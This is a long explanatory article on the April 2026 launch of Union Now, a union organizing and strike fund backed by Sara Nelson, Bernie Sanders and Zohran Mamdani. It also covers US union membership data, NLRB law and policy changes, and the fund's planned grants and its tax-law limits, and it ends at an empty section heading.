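# Bernie Sanders and the "worker power" launch of April 2026: Union Now, American unions and the threat of AI

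## What was launched in New York on 12 April 2026, and by whom?

Union Now is an American nonprofit organization that raises money for workers who are forming a union, striking or bargaining for a contract. Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA (AFA), created it with a few others from the labor movement, and it began collecting donations at a rally in Manhattan on Sunday, 12 April 2026. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who twice ran for the Democratic presidential nomination, gave the closing speech. Zohran Mamdani, New York City's mayor since January, also spoke.

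Nelson founded Union Now, though headlines tended to lead with Sanders and Mamdani, who were much better known than anyone who had built the organization. Wimbish (2026), writing in the liberal magazine The American Prospect, called it Nelson's "brainchild", and Daly (2026), in *Sanders and Mamdani back launch of nonprofit to support union organizing*, wrote that the two politicians "threw their support behind" it. Sanders told Wimbish that millions of workers want a union but fear losing their jobs over it, and he credited Nelson with trying to help them.

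Most of the other founders come from unions. Wimbish lists Richard Bensinger, a former organizing director of the AFL-CIO (the federation to which most American unions belong) who later mentored the baristas who started the Starbucks campaign; Jon Hiatt, the federation's former general counsel; Faye Guenther, who heads a local of the food and commercial workers' union; and Courtney Laudick, a lobbyist for the nurses' union. She also names Evan Sutton, an organizer of the protests against Tesla, and the labor journalist Hamilton Nolan. Nolan, however, says he has "no formal role" and has only helped informally, according to LRI Online's *Big Labor's New Strike Fund Is Open for Business* (2026).

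### How American workers get a union

A union is an organization through which workers bargain with their employer as a group. In the United States they usually have to win that right one workplace or one company at a time. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, runs the elections in which employees of most private companies vote on whether to have a union. It also rules on unfair labor practices, meaning conduct that federal labor law forbids, such as firing someone for organizing. Airlines are governed by a separate law and agency, so the drive to unionize Delta's flight attendants, which Nelson's own union leads, does not go through the NLRB. Teachers, police officers and other state and local employees depend on state law, and public workers lack bargaining rights in half the states, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Building Worker Power*.

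Winning the vote obliges the employer to bargain but does not by itself raise anyone's pay. The employer and the new union must then agree on a first contract, which can take years, and some never do. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), told the rally that her union had organized 283 new units (groups of employees who bargain together) since 2022, and that 76 units still had no first contract. These figures come from *Weingarten, AFA's Nelson, plus Sanders and Mamdani, help launch pro-union non-profit* in People's World. If all 76 are among the 283, more than a quarter of the units the AFT had organized since 2022 still had no contract.

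Workers who strike lose their wages, so many unions use members' dues to build a strike fund that replaces part of that pay. People who are still trying to form a union have paid no dues and often have no fund to draw on. Nelson wants Union Now to use donated money to help across many unions at once. Wimbish introduced this as a centralized strike fund, something she said American labor had never had. That is slightly overstated, because she describes an earlier one in her own article. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, then a federation of factory and mining unions, paid for its major organizing drives in auto and steel from a central organizing and strike fund. The money came from a few established unions, chiefly the mine workers and the clothing workers. Union Now's appeal to the general public for donations is newer.

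The term "union density" came up in nearly every speech that day. It means the share of employed wage and salary workers who are union members, which is about 10 percent in the United States. People's World puts it at 7 percent in the private sector and about a third in government.

### The rally at Terminal 5

The event, titled "Union Now: Building the Labor Movement", took place at Terminal 5, a music venue on the west side of Midtown. (People's World wrongly places the crowd on a Hudson River pier, and it is the only source for some of the quotations below.) Sanders's campaign committee, Friends of Bernie Sanders, ran the sign-up page, according to Hoodline's *Bernie And Mamdani Bring Union Heat To Midtown Labor Rally* (2026), a preview that its publisher labels as AI-assisted. Entry was free with a reservation. Nelson was master of ceremonies, according to the Communications Workers of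 America, or CWA, the larger union to which her flight attendants belong. The singer Josh Ritter opened, and Nelson joined him for "This Land Is Your Land".

Nelson argued that employers can often outlast workers in a dispute. "Too often, the boss has all the power to starve workers during a fight," she told the crowd, according to Common Dreams (2026), and she promised that Union Now would work directly with unions to give workers the means to win. According to CWA, she traced the decline of unions to 1981, when Ronald Reagan fired the striking air traffic controllers, although union density had peaked in the 1950s. People's World also quotes her as saying that 70 percent of workers want a union and 10 percent have one. But the 70 percent in the polls that Wimbish cites is the share of Americans who approve of unions, and plenty of people approve of unions without wanting to join one.

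The workers on stage came from Delta, Amazon, Starbucks, REI, Wells Fargo, Microsoft, Whole Foods and New York University, among others. Several made the case for a fund more concretely than the officials did. Brittany Norris, a flight attendant on the organizing committee at Delta, said that strikes and public actions cost money and take up a lot of workers' time. Jerome Sloss, who delivers for Amazon and belongs to a Teamsters local, said he was doing what he could to organize his coworkers, but that high living costs and tiredness often made it hard to get through to them. He also said, more bluntly than any of the politicians, that rallies would get them nothing unless they were willing to stop work.

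Steve Buckley, an organizer at the outdoor retailer REI's store in SoHo, said the campaign there began during the pandemic, when customers without masks were threatening staff and the company did nothing. He said ten more stores had organized since, and the dispute was now about firings and mass layoffs. When people ask him why he doesn't find a better job, he tells them he is getting one by organizing the job he has.

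Weingarten called for a living wage, a dignified retirement, affordable health care and child care, and good public schools, which she said should not count as radical. She thought unions were the only way to get them. Her interest in Union Now was more practical and concerned those 76 units without a contract. She said people who want to organize would know that someone had their back.

Mamdani's speech is the only one with an official text, the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers Remarks With Senator Bernie Sanders* (2026). Most of it praises New York as "a union town". Near the end, he called higher union density the most effective tool against income inequality and welcomed an organization devoted to raising union density. Organizing drives and strikes "can frankly be lonely work", he said, and his administration would stand beside the people doing it. Most of what he offered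 from the city was already in place, above all a deputy mayor for economic justice, Julie Su, who led the Labor Department under President Biden. He announced no city money for Union Now.

Sanders spoke last. He warned that "the worst is yet to come" unless the country fundamentally transforms its economic and political systems, and said that for the middle class to survive, "status quo politics and status quo economics is no longer good enough". Most of the speech was about billionaires. He said that Elon Musk owned more wealth than the bottom 53 percent of Americans, that the very rich believed in their "divine right to rule" like monarchs of the 19th century, and that Musk and his friends could go to hell. He made broad demands for a rebuilt trade union movement, an end to the influence of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), and a Democratic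 Party that belongs to the working class. Much of this was his standing speech. The "divine right" line also appears in the highlights ScheerPost (2026) published of an address he gave in Los Angeles that February in support of a tax on billionaires.

### What Sanders and Mamdani said about AI

Mamdani mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) in only one sentence of his speech: "AI and robots are coming for human jobs." He then immediately turned to the erosion of worker protections and to companies that treat exploitation as a business model.

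No written transcript of Sanders's speech seems to exist, though CWA links to a video of the entire event. In print, his remarks on AI appear only in paraphrase. The fullest version is a news report that the Brazilian site Ubiratã Online reposted without naming the original outlet. According to that report, Sanders supported his warning of worse to come by citing Musk's investment in robots and AI to replace workers, and a plan by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, to raise $100 billion to buy manufacturing companies and automate them. This unattributed report is weak evidence on its own, but Sanders makes the same points about both men in an article on his Senate website, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*. Fuller, who attended the event, also wrote in Rolling Stone that Mamdani and Sanders both presented AI and robotics as major threats to workers (*Can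 America's Working Class Organize Before AI Crushes It?*).

Sanders raised AI at the rally as another thing that billionaires were imposing on everyone else. The audience agreed with him. Fuller heard a man in the crowd shout an obscenity about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others applaud. A member of a carpenters' union told Fuller that AI would hit like a "freight train" and that neither party had a plan for it.

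Sanders went further in an interview with Fuller after the event. He called AI and robotics by far the most consequential industrial revolution in history. When Fuller asked whether he thought job losses were inevitable, Sanders did not answer directly but talked about who benefits. He saw nothing wrong with robots if they let people work 20 hours a week instead of 40 with no loss of pay. Mamdani's sentence presents the machines as the threat, whereas Sanders's complaint is about their owners. Sanders also said he would hold an event on AI with labor leaders in Washington that Thursday. This was the 16 April press conference that Shapero covered for The Hill in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*.

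### Where the phrase "worker power" comes from

The new organization is called Union Now, but many readers read about its launch under the description "worker power". Wilkins (2026), in *Sanders Leads Launch of 'Worker Power' Movement to Fight 'Status Quo Economics'*, reported the rally for Common Dreams and described it as the start of a movement "to strengthen the labor movement and expand worker power across the country". He put those words in quotation marks without attributing them to anyone, and they may come from publicity for the event.

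The phrase "worker power" was in common use well before April 2026. It means workers' ability to influence their pay, their conditions and the use of technology at work, chiefly by acting together. The AFL-CIO and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, already had a joint project with the phrase in its title. In September 2026 the NYC Mayor's Office (2026) announced an Office of Worker Power, which is part of the city government and separate from Union Now.

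Wilkins's opening sentence lists Republican policies, union-busting corporations and the "imminent threat" of AI as the pressures on American workers. People have since repeated the list as if it came from Sanders, but it is the reporter's own summary and only partly matches what the speakers said. Union-busting fits best, since it came up throughout the workers' stories and Sanders told Fuller that companies break labor law every day with impunity. AI fits too, with the differences between the two men already described. Republican policies fit least well. Sanders attacked Donald Trump and "his fellow oligarchs", but Mamdani complained of eroding protections without blaming any party in his speech. When Fuller asked Sanders why unions had shrunk over 40 years, he began with trade, citing the NAFTA agreement with Mexico and Canada and permanent normal trade relations with China, both of which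 Bill Clinton, a Democrat, signed into law.

### The tour, and who covered the launch

Common Dreams describes the rally as part of "Fighting Oligarchy", the tour on which Sanders has been attacking Trump and his wealthy supporters and pressing Democrats to resist them. The tour's largest crowds were far bigger than a Manhattan music venue could hold. His team counted 36,000 people in Los Angeles in April 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Bernie Sanders warns of 'extraordinary danger' facing U.S. under Trump* (2025). That September the tour came to Brooklyn College, where Sanders campaigned for Mamdani, then a candidate.

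He and Nelson were working together before the tour. In June 2022 they rallied in Chicago with Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters, and AFA-CWA's *AFA, Teamsters, and Bernie Rally in Chicago to Fight Corporate Greed* (2022) celebrated the momentum of organizing at Delta, Amazon and Starbucks. Nearly four years later Nelson named the same three companies to Wimbish as likely first targets for Union Now's money. Many prominent people had supported those campaigns in the meantime, but their support had not been enough to finish them.

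Nearly everyone who reported on the launch at length was sympathetic to it. Common Dreams describes its output as "news & progressive opinion", The American Prospect is a liberal magazine, People's World grew out of the Communist press, and CWA is the parent of Nelson's union. This matters little for who spoke and what they said, since the accounts mostly agree and the mayor's text matches the reporters' quotations. It matters more for the questions nobody pressed on the day. LRI Online, which writes for employers, predicted that workers might never see the donations, but offered no evidence. A better-founded doubt came from the financial blog Naked Capitalism. An editor introducing a repost of Wilkins said he had searched several websites for details of Union Now's plans and found none, and he wondered whether the rally was a "one-off feel-good event". Wimbish's article partly answered him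 a week later by including Nelson's outline of how the grants would work. People's World noted that none of the speakers at Terminal 5 said where the start-up money was coming from.

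## Why do so few American workers belong to unions when most people approve of them?

In 2025, 10.0 percent of American wage and salary workers belonged to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). In August 2026, 71 percent of adults approved of unions, according to Gallup's *Record-High 47% Want Unions to Have More Influence*. Approving of unions takes no effort, but getting one usually means winning a vote and then a contract from an employer who would often prefer not to sign.

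### The membership figures

The Bureau asks people in a large household survey whether they belong to a union and, if not, whether a union contract covers their job. In 2025, 14.7 million workers were members. Union contracts covered another 1.8 million who weren't members, so unions represented 16.5 million workers in total. Reporters often confuse the two figures. For example, *Labor union participation is on the rise* (Munis, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes all 16.5 million as union members.

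The 16.5 million is the highest number since 2009, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Workers' resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025* (McNicholas, Poydock and Shierholz, 2026). It rose by 463,000 in a year, but employment grew as well, so the membership rate went only from 9.9 to 10.0 percent. The left-leaning think tank CEPR called its analysis *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025*, and the conservative Capital Research Center also saw no revival. The survey has no October data because of the government shutdown, but this probably made little difference to the national total. When McNicholas and colleagues left October out of the 2024 figures too, they still found an increase of 439,000.

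Government and private business look like two different countries. About 7.3 million members work in government, where the rate is 32.9 percent, and 7.4 million work in the much larger private sector, where it is 5.9 percent. (The 7 percent that People's World gave for the private sector is close to the share of workers with a union contract, 6.8 percent.)

The Bureau's comparable figures begin in 1983, when 20.1 percent of workers were union members. Older estimates put the peak in the 1950s, at roughly 30 percent according to the Economic Policy Institute and one in three according to Munis. Most of the decline since 1983 has been in private companies, where the rate fell from about 17 to 6 percent. In government it fell from about 37 to 33 percent.

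Union density falls unless unions keep organizing, because new businesses start without a union and old unionized ones close. Raising it by one percentage point would now take almost 1.5 million additional members. But workers and unions filed 2,633 petitions for NLRB elections in 2025, down from 3,286 the year before, according to Axios' *Record 47% of Americans want more powerful unions* (2026). Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, estimated in *Unions Reach Decades-High Approval Rating* (2026) that filings in 2026 were on pace to end about 22 percent below the 2024 peak. Even if every 2025 petition had produced a union, each would have had to bring in an average of more than 550 workers to raise density by one point, and most of the groups that vote are far smaller.

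### Approving of unions and wanting one

The 70 percent that Sara Nelson cited at the rally is the share of people who approve of unions in a Gallup poll. The poll covers all adults, including retired people, managers and union members.

A better question for her purpose is how people would vote if their own workplace held a union election now. Ahlquist, Grumbach and Kochan (2024), in *The rise of the 'union curious'*, collected surveys since 1977 in which nonunion workers answered some version of this question. The claim that 43 percent of nonunion workers would vote for a union comes from the most recent survey, in 2023. McNicholas and colleagues multiplied that share by the 130.2 million workers without union representation and concluded that more than 50 million people wanted a union but couldn't get one. The 2023 survey is weak evidence for a national estimate, because it had only 521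 nonunion respondents, whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

Other surveys give quite different impressions, depending on how they put the question:

| Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Would you vote for a union at your workplace? | 27% for |
| 1994 | The same | 31% for |
| 2017 | The same, without a "don't know" option | 48% for, 52% against |
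| June 2022 | How interested are you in joining a union? | 11% extremely, 58% not at all |
| 2023 | Would you vote for a union at your workplace? | 43% for |

The June 2022 answers come from Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Labor Unions at Highest Point Since 1965* (2022), and the others from the two Economic Policy Institute reports. Gallup's 58 percent is the best single number in support of the view that most workers don't want a union. But it measures something a little different, since workers at a nonunion workplace usually have no union to join, and some might vote for one without being eager to become members.

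Many people don't know whether they would vote for a union. In three of the four surveys that Ahlquist and colleagues compared from 2018 onward, "don't know" was the most common answer by a wide margin. Most of these people seem to be truly undecided. When the 2022 survey asked some of them which way they leaned, over 80 percent still couldn't say, and in the 2023 survey 70 percent of the undecided said they did not know enough about unions or what one would do to their job. The evidence suggests that between a third and a half of nonunion workers would vote for a union today. That is well below the 70 percent of people who approve of unions, but several times the share of workers who have one.

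The rise from 27 to 43 percent may also overstate how much support for unions grew. In 1977 about a quarter of workers were already union members, so the people outside unions were disproportionately those who didn't want one. If every member would have voted to keep the union, total support was about 45 percent of all workers in 1977 and 49 percent in 2023. By this rough estimate, the share of workers who wanted a union hardly changed, while the share who belonged to one fell by more than half.

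### From signing cards to a first contract

Organizing normally starts with workers signing cards that say they want a particular union to represent them. Once 30 percent of a group have signed, the union can ask the NLRB for an election. Most organizers wait for many more signatures. Ahlquist and colleagues put the usual threshold for going public at 70 percent, because support tends to shrink once the employer responds.

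During this period an employer may argue against the union, hire consultants and train supervisors to make the company's case. It may not threaten workers, spy on their organizing, promise them benefits for staying out or fire them for taking part. A worker who loses her job this way can file a charge with the NLRB, whose general counsel decides whether to prosecute. If she wins, the employer must offer her the job back and pay her lost wages, minus what she earned elsewhere in the meantime. It must also post a notice promising to obey the law. The NLRB cannot fine the company, so if the worker quickly found another job, the company may owe her almost nothing. Her coworkers may have been discouraged from organizing long before the appeals are over.

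In 2022 the NLRB tried to make violations more expensive with its Thryv decision, which let workers recover other financial losses resulting from an unfair labor practice, such as credit card interest or even a lost home. According to *A New NLRB Majority*, by the law firm Taft, two federal appeals courts have rejected such awards and another has upheld them, so what a fired worker can recover depends partly on which court hears the case.

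A union that can show majority support may ask the employer to recognize it without a vote, and some employers do. Under the NLRB's 2023 Cemex decision, an employer that gets such a request has two weeks to recognize the union or ask for an election (Franczek, *Sixth Circuit Rejects NLRB's Cemex Bargaining Order Framework*). If it chooses an election and then breaks the law seriously enough to invalidate the vote, the NLRB can order it to bargain based on the cards workers signed. Before Cemex, the NLRB usually ordered a new election instead.

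A court ruling in March 2026 put that protection in doubt. Brown-Forman, the owner of the Woodford Reserve bourbon distillery, had given its workers raises of $4 an hour and free bottles of bourbon during an organizing campaign. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the company had committed unfair labor practices but threw out the order to bargain, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB's Cemex Ruling to Police Elections*. The judges held that the NLRB had no authority to create the Cemex rule the way it did. The law firm Proskauer predicted in *On the Rocks* that the NLRB would probably keep applying the rule elsewhere until it or the Supreme Court overturned it. In October the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by Cemex itself, a building-materials company, against the order to bargain with its drivers' union, Law360's *Supreme Court Won't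 Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case* reported. The order against Cemex therefore stands, but the Court did not decide whether the rule is lawful.

Before a vote, many employers call workers into meetings on paid time to hear the case against the union. For decades they could discipline anyone who refused to go. The NLRB ruled in 2024 that such compulsory meetings are illegal, and McNicholas and colleagues count 14 states that have passed their own laws against them. California's law is blocked. *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law* (Bruenig, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court held in October 2026 that the law restricts employers' speech. Employers' groups say the meetings give workers information they are entitled to have. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 National Survey on Unions* (2025) found that 72 percent of voters agreed with its position, but the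 statement they chose combined two ideas, that workers may learn something important at such meetings and that the government should stay out of the issue.

If most of those voting choose the union, the NLRB certifies it. An employer that thinks the election was unfair can object, but it cannot challenge a certification directly in court. It has to refuse to bargain, let the NLRB find that it has broken the law, and appeal that finding. This can take years, and an employer that loses only has to begin the negotiations it should have begun at the start. Early in 2026, in a case about a hospital in Longmont, Colorado, the NLRB declined to make such employers pay workers what they might have gained from a contract. It considered such a rule speculative and thought it would make agreement harder, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), another firm that advises employers.

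Both sides must meet and bargain in good faith, but the law does not require them to agree. An employer may lawfully reject every proposal that costs it money, as long as it is really negotiating. Deliberate stalling is illegal but hard to prove, and the remedy is usually an order to resume bargaining. After a year without a contract, workers can petition for a vote to remove the union, so delay alone can undo an election result.

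### What employers do and what they spend

To gauge how often employers break these rules, the Economic Policy Institute in 2019 matched charges in NLRB records with the union elections of 2016 and 2017. Unions or workers had charged the employer with a violation in 41.5 percent of the elections, and with illegally firing someone in about one in five. Some of these accusations had no merit, but the count also leaves out campaigns that collapsed before a vote and fired workers who never filed a charge.

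Kate Bronfenbrenner of Cornell University found a higher figure in *No Holds Barred* (2009). She drew a random sample of about 1,000 elections held from 1999 to 2003, studied NLRB documents and surveyed the lead union organizer in 562 of the campaigns. By her count, employers fired workers in 34 percent of the campaigns and threatened to close all or part of the workplace in 57 percent. The organizers knew about events that never reached the NLRB, but they were also one side of the dispute, and their campaigns are now more than 20 years old. Together, the two studies support the view that firings are a common accusation and a realistic fear, so Sanders's remark about workers afraid of losing their jobs is reasonable. They don't give a precise rate for 2026.

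The Economic Policy Institute and LaborLab, a group that monitors anti-union consultants, estimate that companies spend $1.7 billion a year on fighting unions, a figure that has circulated widely since May 2026. According to Munis, about $442 million of that pays for most of the services that people would recognize as an anti-union campaign. The total also includes lawyers who represent employers in legal proceedings, whom a company may need even if it has no plan to break a union. Still, $442 million comes to nearly $170,000 for each election petition filed in 2025, although some of the money goes to campaigns that never reach a petition.

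Direct evidence is incomplete. Employers must report what they pay consultants to persuade workers, but not what they pay for "advice", a term the law leaves vague. Only 153 employers filed such a report for 2024. Amazon, one of the biggest spenders, disclosed $26 million. Its spokesman told Munis that outside groups spread misinformation and that employees consistently prefer to deal directly with their managers once they have the facts.

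Getting a first contract often takes longer than winning the election. A 2022 Bloomberg Law analysis found that new unions took 465 days on average to sign one. An average like this includes only unions that got a contract, so it leaves out the worst cases. Bronfenbrenner followed all the winners in her sample and found that 52 percent had no contract one year after the election and 37 percent had none after two years. The American Federation of Teachers' 76 units without a contract are consistent with these figures.

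### Federal policy since January 2025

The "Republican policies" mentioned in news reports of the launch were mainly changes at the NLRB and an attack on unions in the federal government.

In January 2025 President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the NLRB. The White House told her that she had unduly disfavored employers and that the agency was not serving the administration's objectives. Her removal left the board with two members, one fewer than it needs to decide cases. Regional offices kept holding elections and could still certify the results, but some employers used the vacancy as a reason to delay certification, according to the Keystone Research Center's *New Data Show That Americans Support Unions*. The board could not rule again until 7 January 2026.

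The Supreme Court has since given the president more power over independent agencies. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), it overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect their members from dismissal, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) noted in a briefing for employers. A future Democratic president could use the same power to dismiss Republican members.

On 7 August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47, along party lines, to confirm James Macy, a Republican, to the National Labor Relations Board and give the Democrat David Prouty a second term (Harrison, *Republicans install anti-worker majority on NLRB*, 2026). Republicans now hold three seats and Democrats one (Foley & Lardner, *Republicans Gain 3-1 Majority on National Labor Relations Board*, 2026), and the fifth is empty. By custom, overturning a precedent takes three votes, and the two Republicans already serving had spent months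 marking decisions they wanted to revisit. The electrical workers' union UE put the number at 28 in *Labor Board Set to Overturn Pro-Worker Decisions* (2026), citing the labor lawyer Matt Bruenig. The ban on compulsory meetings is among the rules at risk.

So far the new majority has moved slowly. It overturned its first precedent on 23 September, ending a set of tests that gave workers some leeway for outbursts on picket lines and in similar situations, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Enforcement had already changed in February, when the general counsel, Crystal Carey, told regional offices to seek early settlements, concentrate on clear violations and keep the tougher remedies for egregious cases.

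Employers welcome all this for the sake of stability. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association complained in *NLRB Shift Could Bring More Predictable Labor Rules* (2026) that the agency had repeatedly rewritten the rules on organizing and workplace policies. The complaint has some merit, since each new majority tends to reverse the last one's decisions. But reversing 28 more decisions would change the rules yet again, so stability is an odd reason to support it.

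The change was more drastic for federal employees. In March 2025 Trump signed an order that took collective bargaining rights from more than a million of them. He relied on a 1978 law that lets a president exclude agencies whose main work is intelligence, investigation or national security. The administration applied that description very broadly, including to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The White House said that unions were obstructing the president's agenda. District judges blocked the order in 2025, but appeals courts allowed it to take effect while the lawsuits continued. The House voted in December 2025, with some Republican support, to restore the rights. The bill was still pending in the Senate when McNicholas and colleagues wrote in February 2026.

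The share of federal workers with union representation rose from 29.9 to 31.1 percent in 2025, despite the attacks. McNicholas and colleagues think the attacks drove people toward unions. That may be right, but the survey relies on what workers say, and some may still have reported a union contract after their agency had stopped honoring it.

Congress has also repeatedly blocked labor's main priorities, Axios reported in September. The unions' main bill on private employers, the PRO Act, would among other things introduce fines for unfair labor practices, and the Faster Labor Contracts Act would send stalled first contracts to an arbitrator. Republican voters are divided on unions. Gallup found that 52 percent approve of them, but only 19 percent want them to have more influence and 49 percent want them to have less.

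### What explains the long decline?

These recent events cannot explain a decline that began in the 1950s. Trade, the cause Sanders named first, mostly cannot explain it either. Union density had already fallen from about a third to a fifth by 1983, before NAFTA took effect in 1994 and Congress approved permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000. Trade did contribute to the later decline, because it destroyed unionized factory jobs and because employers that can credibly threaten to move have an advantage in bargaining. But it has little to do with why hotel workers and shop assistants rarely have a union.

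The shift from factories to services can explain only part of the decline. Some services have very few union members. In 2025 the membership rate was 0.8 percent in finance and 1.8 percent in restaurants and bars, against 17.8 percent in utilities, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But the rate also collapsed within manufacturing, to about 8 percent, so keeping the factories would not have prevented the decline. Teaching, which is also a service, has one of the highest membership rates in the country.

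State laws have a more limited effect. In 26 states, "right-to-work" laws forbid contracts that require nonmembers to pay a fee toward the cost of representing them. Workers there can get the benefits of a contract for free, which leaves unions with less money. It is hard to say how much these laws reduce membership, because states where unions were already weak were the most likely to pass them. The South, where most states have these laws, accounted for 46 percent of the net growth in represented workers in 2025, according to McNicholas and colleagues.

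The Economic Policy Institute attributes the decline mainly to policy and organized opposition. Canada's experience offers some support for this. Canada joined the same trade agreement and also moved from factories to services, yet nearly 30 percent of its employees are union members. Several provinces certify unions on signed cards alone, which gives employers less time to campaign against them. But the share of employees in unions has fallen in Canada too, so American law and employers can't be the whole explanation.

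Employers reply that workers are free to choose and often decline. The Commonwealth Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues that Americans like unions but not enough to join them. Low membership is weak evidence for that, since most nonunion workers have never had a vote on whether to unionize. Most union members haven't either, because they took jobs where a union already existed. Unions usually win the elections that are held, and in 2022 they won 76 percent, according to Ahlquist and colleagues. But organizers seldom ask for an election they expect to lose, so these results don't show what the average worker wants.

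Workers' preferences help explain why union density isn't 50 or 60 percent, but they are much less useful for explaining why it fell, if total support stayed roughly level from 1977 to 2023. Employer opposition fits the private sector's losses better, especially when combined with the constant turnover of businesses, since unions must win again at each new workplace while the employer only has to hold out. It is still uncertain how much of the decline each explains. The large undecided group makes the employers' case harder to judge, because 70 percent of undecided workers in the 2023 survey said they didn't know enough to choose, and in most workplaces nobody has ever asked them.

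## How is Union Now meant to work, and what has it done with its money?

Union Now's founders plan to collect donations in a single national fund and pay them out to workers as grants. They have explained fairly clearly whom they want to pay, but have said much less about how they will choose between applicants. No news report or interview up to December 2026 seems to include how much they have raised or whether anyone has received a grant.

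### Whom the fund is for

Nelson intends Union Now to help three groups: workers who need time to organize, workers illegally fired for organizing, and workers on strike for recognition or a first contract. The grants for organizing are the most unusual part. Nelson told Wimbish that some people want a union but have no time to build one because they work a second job. A grant would replace the pay they lose by cutting their hours at that job. Fired workers would get help with their bills while they contest the dismissal or look for other work.

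It is less clear which strikes would qualify. People's World quoted Nelson as promising at the launch to support "contract strikes too", which could include strikes by established unions whose contracts have run out. But *How to Win the Next 250 Years for the Working Class* (Nelson, 2026) mentions only strikes for recognition and first contracts. The narrower rule would suit a small fund better, because many established unions have their own strike funds.

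How the money would be distributed is also a little unclear. Nelson says it will go directly to workers. The mission statement, as LRI Online summarizes it, emphasizes unions sharing money and tactical support in big campaigns against large employers. Both could be true if unions put forward workers for Union Now to pay, but the founders do not seem to have explained the procedure. Sanders told Wimbish that the support would be legal as well as financial, while Nelson has described only financial support.

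Jaz Brisack, a cofounder of the Starbucks baristas' union, thinks such a fund would have filled a critical need there. In the summer of 2021 Brisack assured Cassie Fleischer, a doubtful coworker in Buffalo, that Starbucks would not fire her. The following February the company fired seven workers in Memphis and then others around the country, starting with Fleischer. In *What Starbucks Taught Me About Union-Busting*, Brisack (2026) says organizers scrambled to set up GoFundMe appeals each time. Some did well, including one for a store manager who had lost their job for whistleblowing. Others never caught on or had too many people relying on them, like the appeal for workers in Ithaca, New York, where Starbucks had closed every store. Brisack is not a neutral witness, but this is a good argument for pooling the money, because workers still have to pay rent when their story attracts fewer donations.

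Unions could pay for more of this themselves, but Nelson says in People's World that even spending all their money on organizing would not be enough, and that they also have to represent their existing members.

### Who chooses the campaigns

Nelson and Faye Guenther led the creation of Union Now, according to Brisack. Two of the other founders, Richard Bensinger and Jon Hiatt, used to work for the AFL-CIO, but the federation is not a founder. Michael Byrne, a retired editor of the federation's newspaper, wrote in an online comment that the federation should join. Another commenter wanted to keep the federation well away because of its history of purging leftists.

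Guenther's experience may help explain why Union Now focuses so much on first contracts. Her local of the food and commercial workers' union covers Washington state and parts of Oregon and Idaho. In *UFCW 3000's Faye Guenther on Worker Power and Growth*, from America's Work Force Union Podcast, she said workers do not really have a union until they have a first contract, and should prepare early for a possible strike to get one. She also thinks unions have spent enormous sums trying to change labor law through elections, with little success, and that better laws will come only after unions have grown.

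Workers were supposed to be able to apply for grants after the first round of fundraising. In April the founders were still deciding how to approve applications and were considering a council of workers to do it. They do not seem to have announced a decision since.

The question matters because some of the founders have campaigns of their own. The likely first recipients include workers at Delta, which Nelson's own union is trying to organize, and at Starbucks, where Bensinger mentored the first organizers. LRI Online also lists REI. Founders can properly help the campaigns they know best, but someone organizing a small, little-known warehouse might reasonably wonder about her chances, and several online commenters asked how Union Now would choose. A workers' council would help if its members came from many industries and stayed out of decisions about their own campaigns.

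Nelson favors starting with famous companies because she thinks huge wins there would help every other campaign. In her June essay she pointed to Starbucks, where a vote by 19 baristas in Buffalo in 2021 set off organizing in coffee shops across the country. But the same example could support the opposite policy, since few people would have picked 19 baristas as a national priority before they won.

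### What a charity may and may not do

Weingarten told the rally that Union Now was a 501(c)(3) charity. (People's World printed the number as "510(c)3".) Donors who itemize can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3), and many foundations prefer to give to one. Unions have a different tax status, 501(c)(5), and gifts to them are not deductible. In exchange for the deduction, a charity must serve a public purpose. It may not enrich the people who run it, may do only limited lobbying, and may never support or oppose a candidate for public office.

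Strike pay may count as charity under tax law, even though strikers want better pay and conditions for themselves, because the law treats relieving poverty and distress as charitable. It also treats defending legal rights as charitable, and that could plausibly include defending the right to organize. During the Hollywood strikes of 2023, two charities, the Entertainment Community Fund and the SAG-AFTRA Foundation, helped writers and actors get by, and George Clooney, Oprah Winfrey and several other celebrities gave at least $1 million each, according to The Conversation's *What are strike funds* (2023).

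A charity is safest if it helps people according to need, under written rules, and records who received what and why. A union can simply pay every striker the same amount each week. Union Now would find equal payments harder to justify for flight attendants with savings than for baristas who are behind on their rent.

Elected politicians may help launch a charity and raise money for it, as long as nobody uses it for an election campaign. Neither Sanders nor Mamdani was up for election in 2026, and the NYC Mayor's Office published Mamdani's speech as official remarks. Sanders's call for a different kind of Democratic Party was political but was not an endorsement of a candidate.

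Sanders's campaign committee ran the sign-up page for the rally, and Wimbish reported that it was unclear whether Union Now's famous supporters would lend it their mailing lists for fundraising. A campaign can generally lend its list to a charity, but a charity that gave a campaign its donor list for free would risk its tax status.

The same rules limit what Union Now can do about labor law. It could publish a report on illegal firings or do a little lobbying for the PRO Act, but it could not tell people to vote against senators who oppose the bill. Groups that want to do both kinds of work often set up a 501(c)(4) alongside the charity. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit and do some election work, but donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

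Grants to organizers also carry a risk under labor law. In *NLRB v. Savair* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a union had tainted an election by offering to waive its initiation fee for workers who signed up before the vote. An employer that lost an election could argue that a cash grant was a similar inducement. Union Now would have a good answer if it had paid a few organizers for their time, but a much weaker one if it had paid most of the eligible voters.

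### What $1 million would buy

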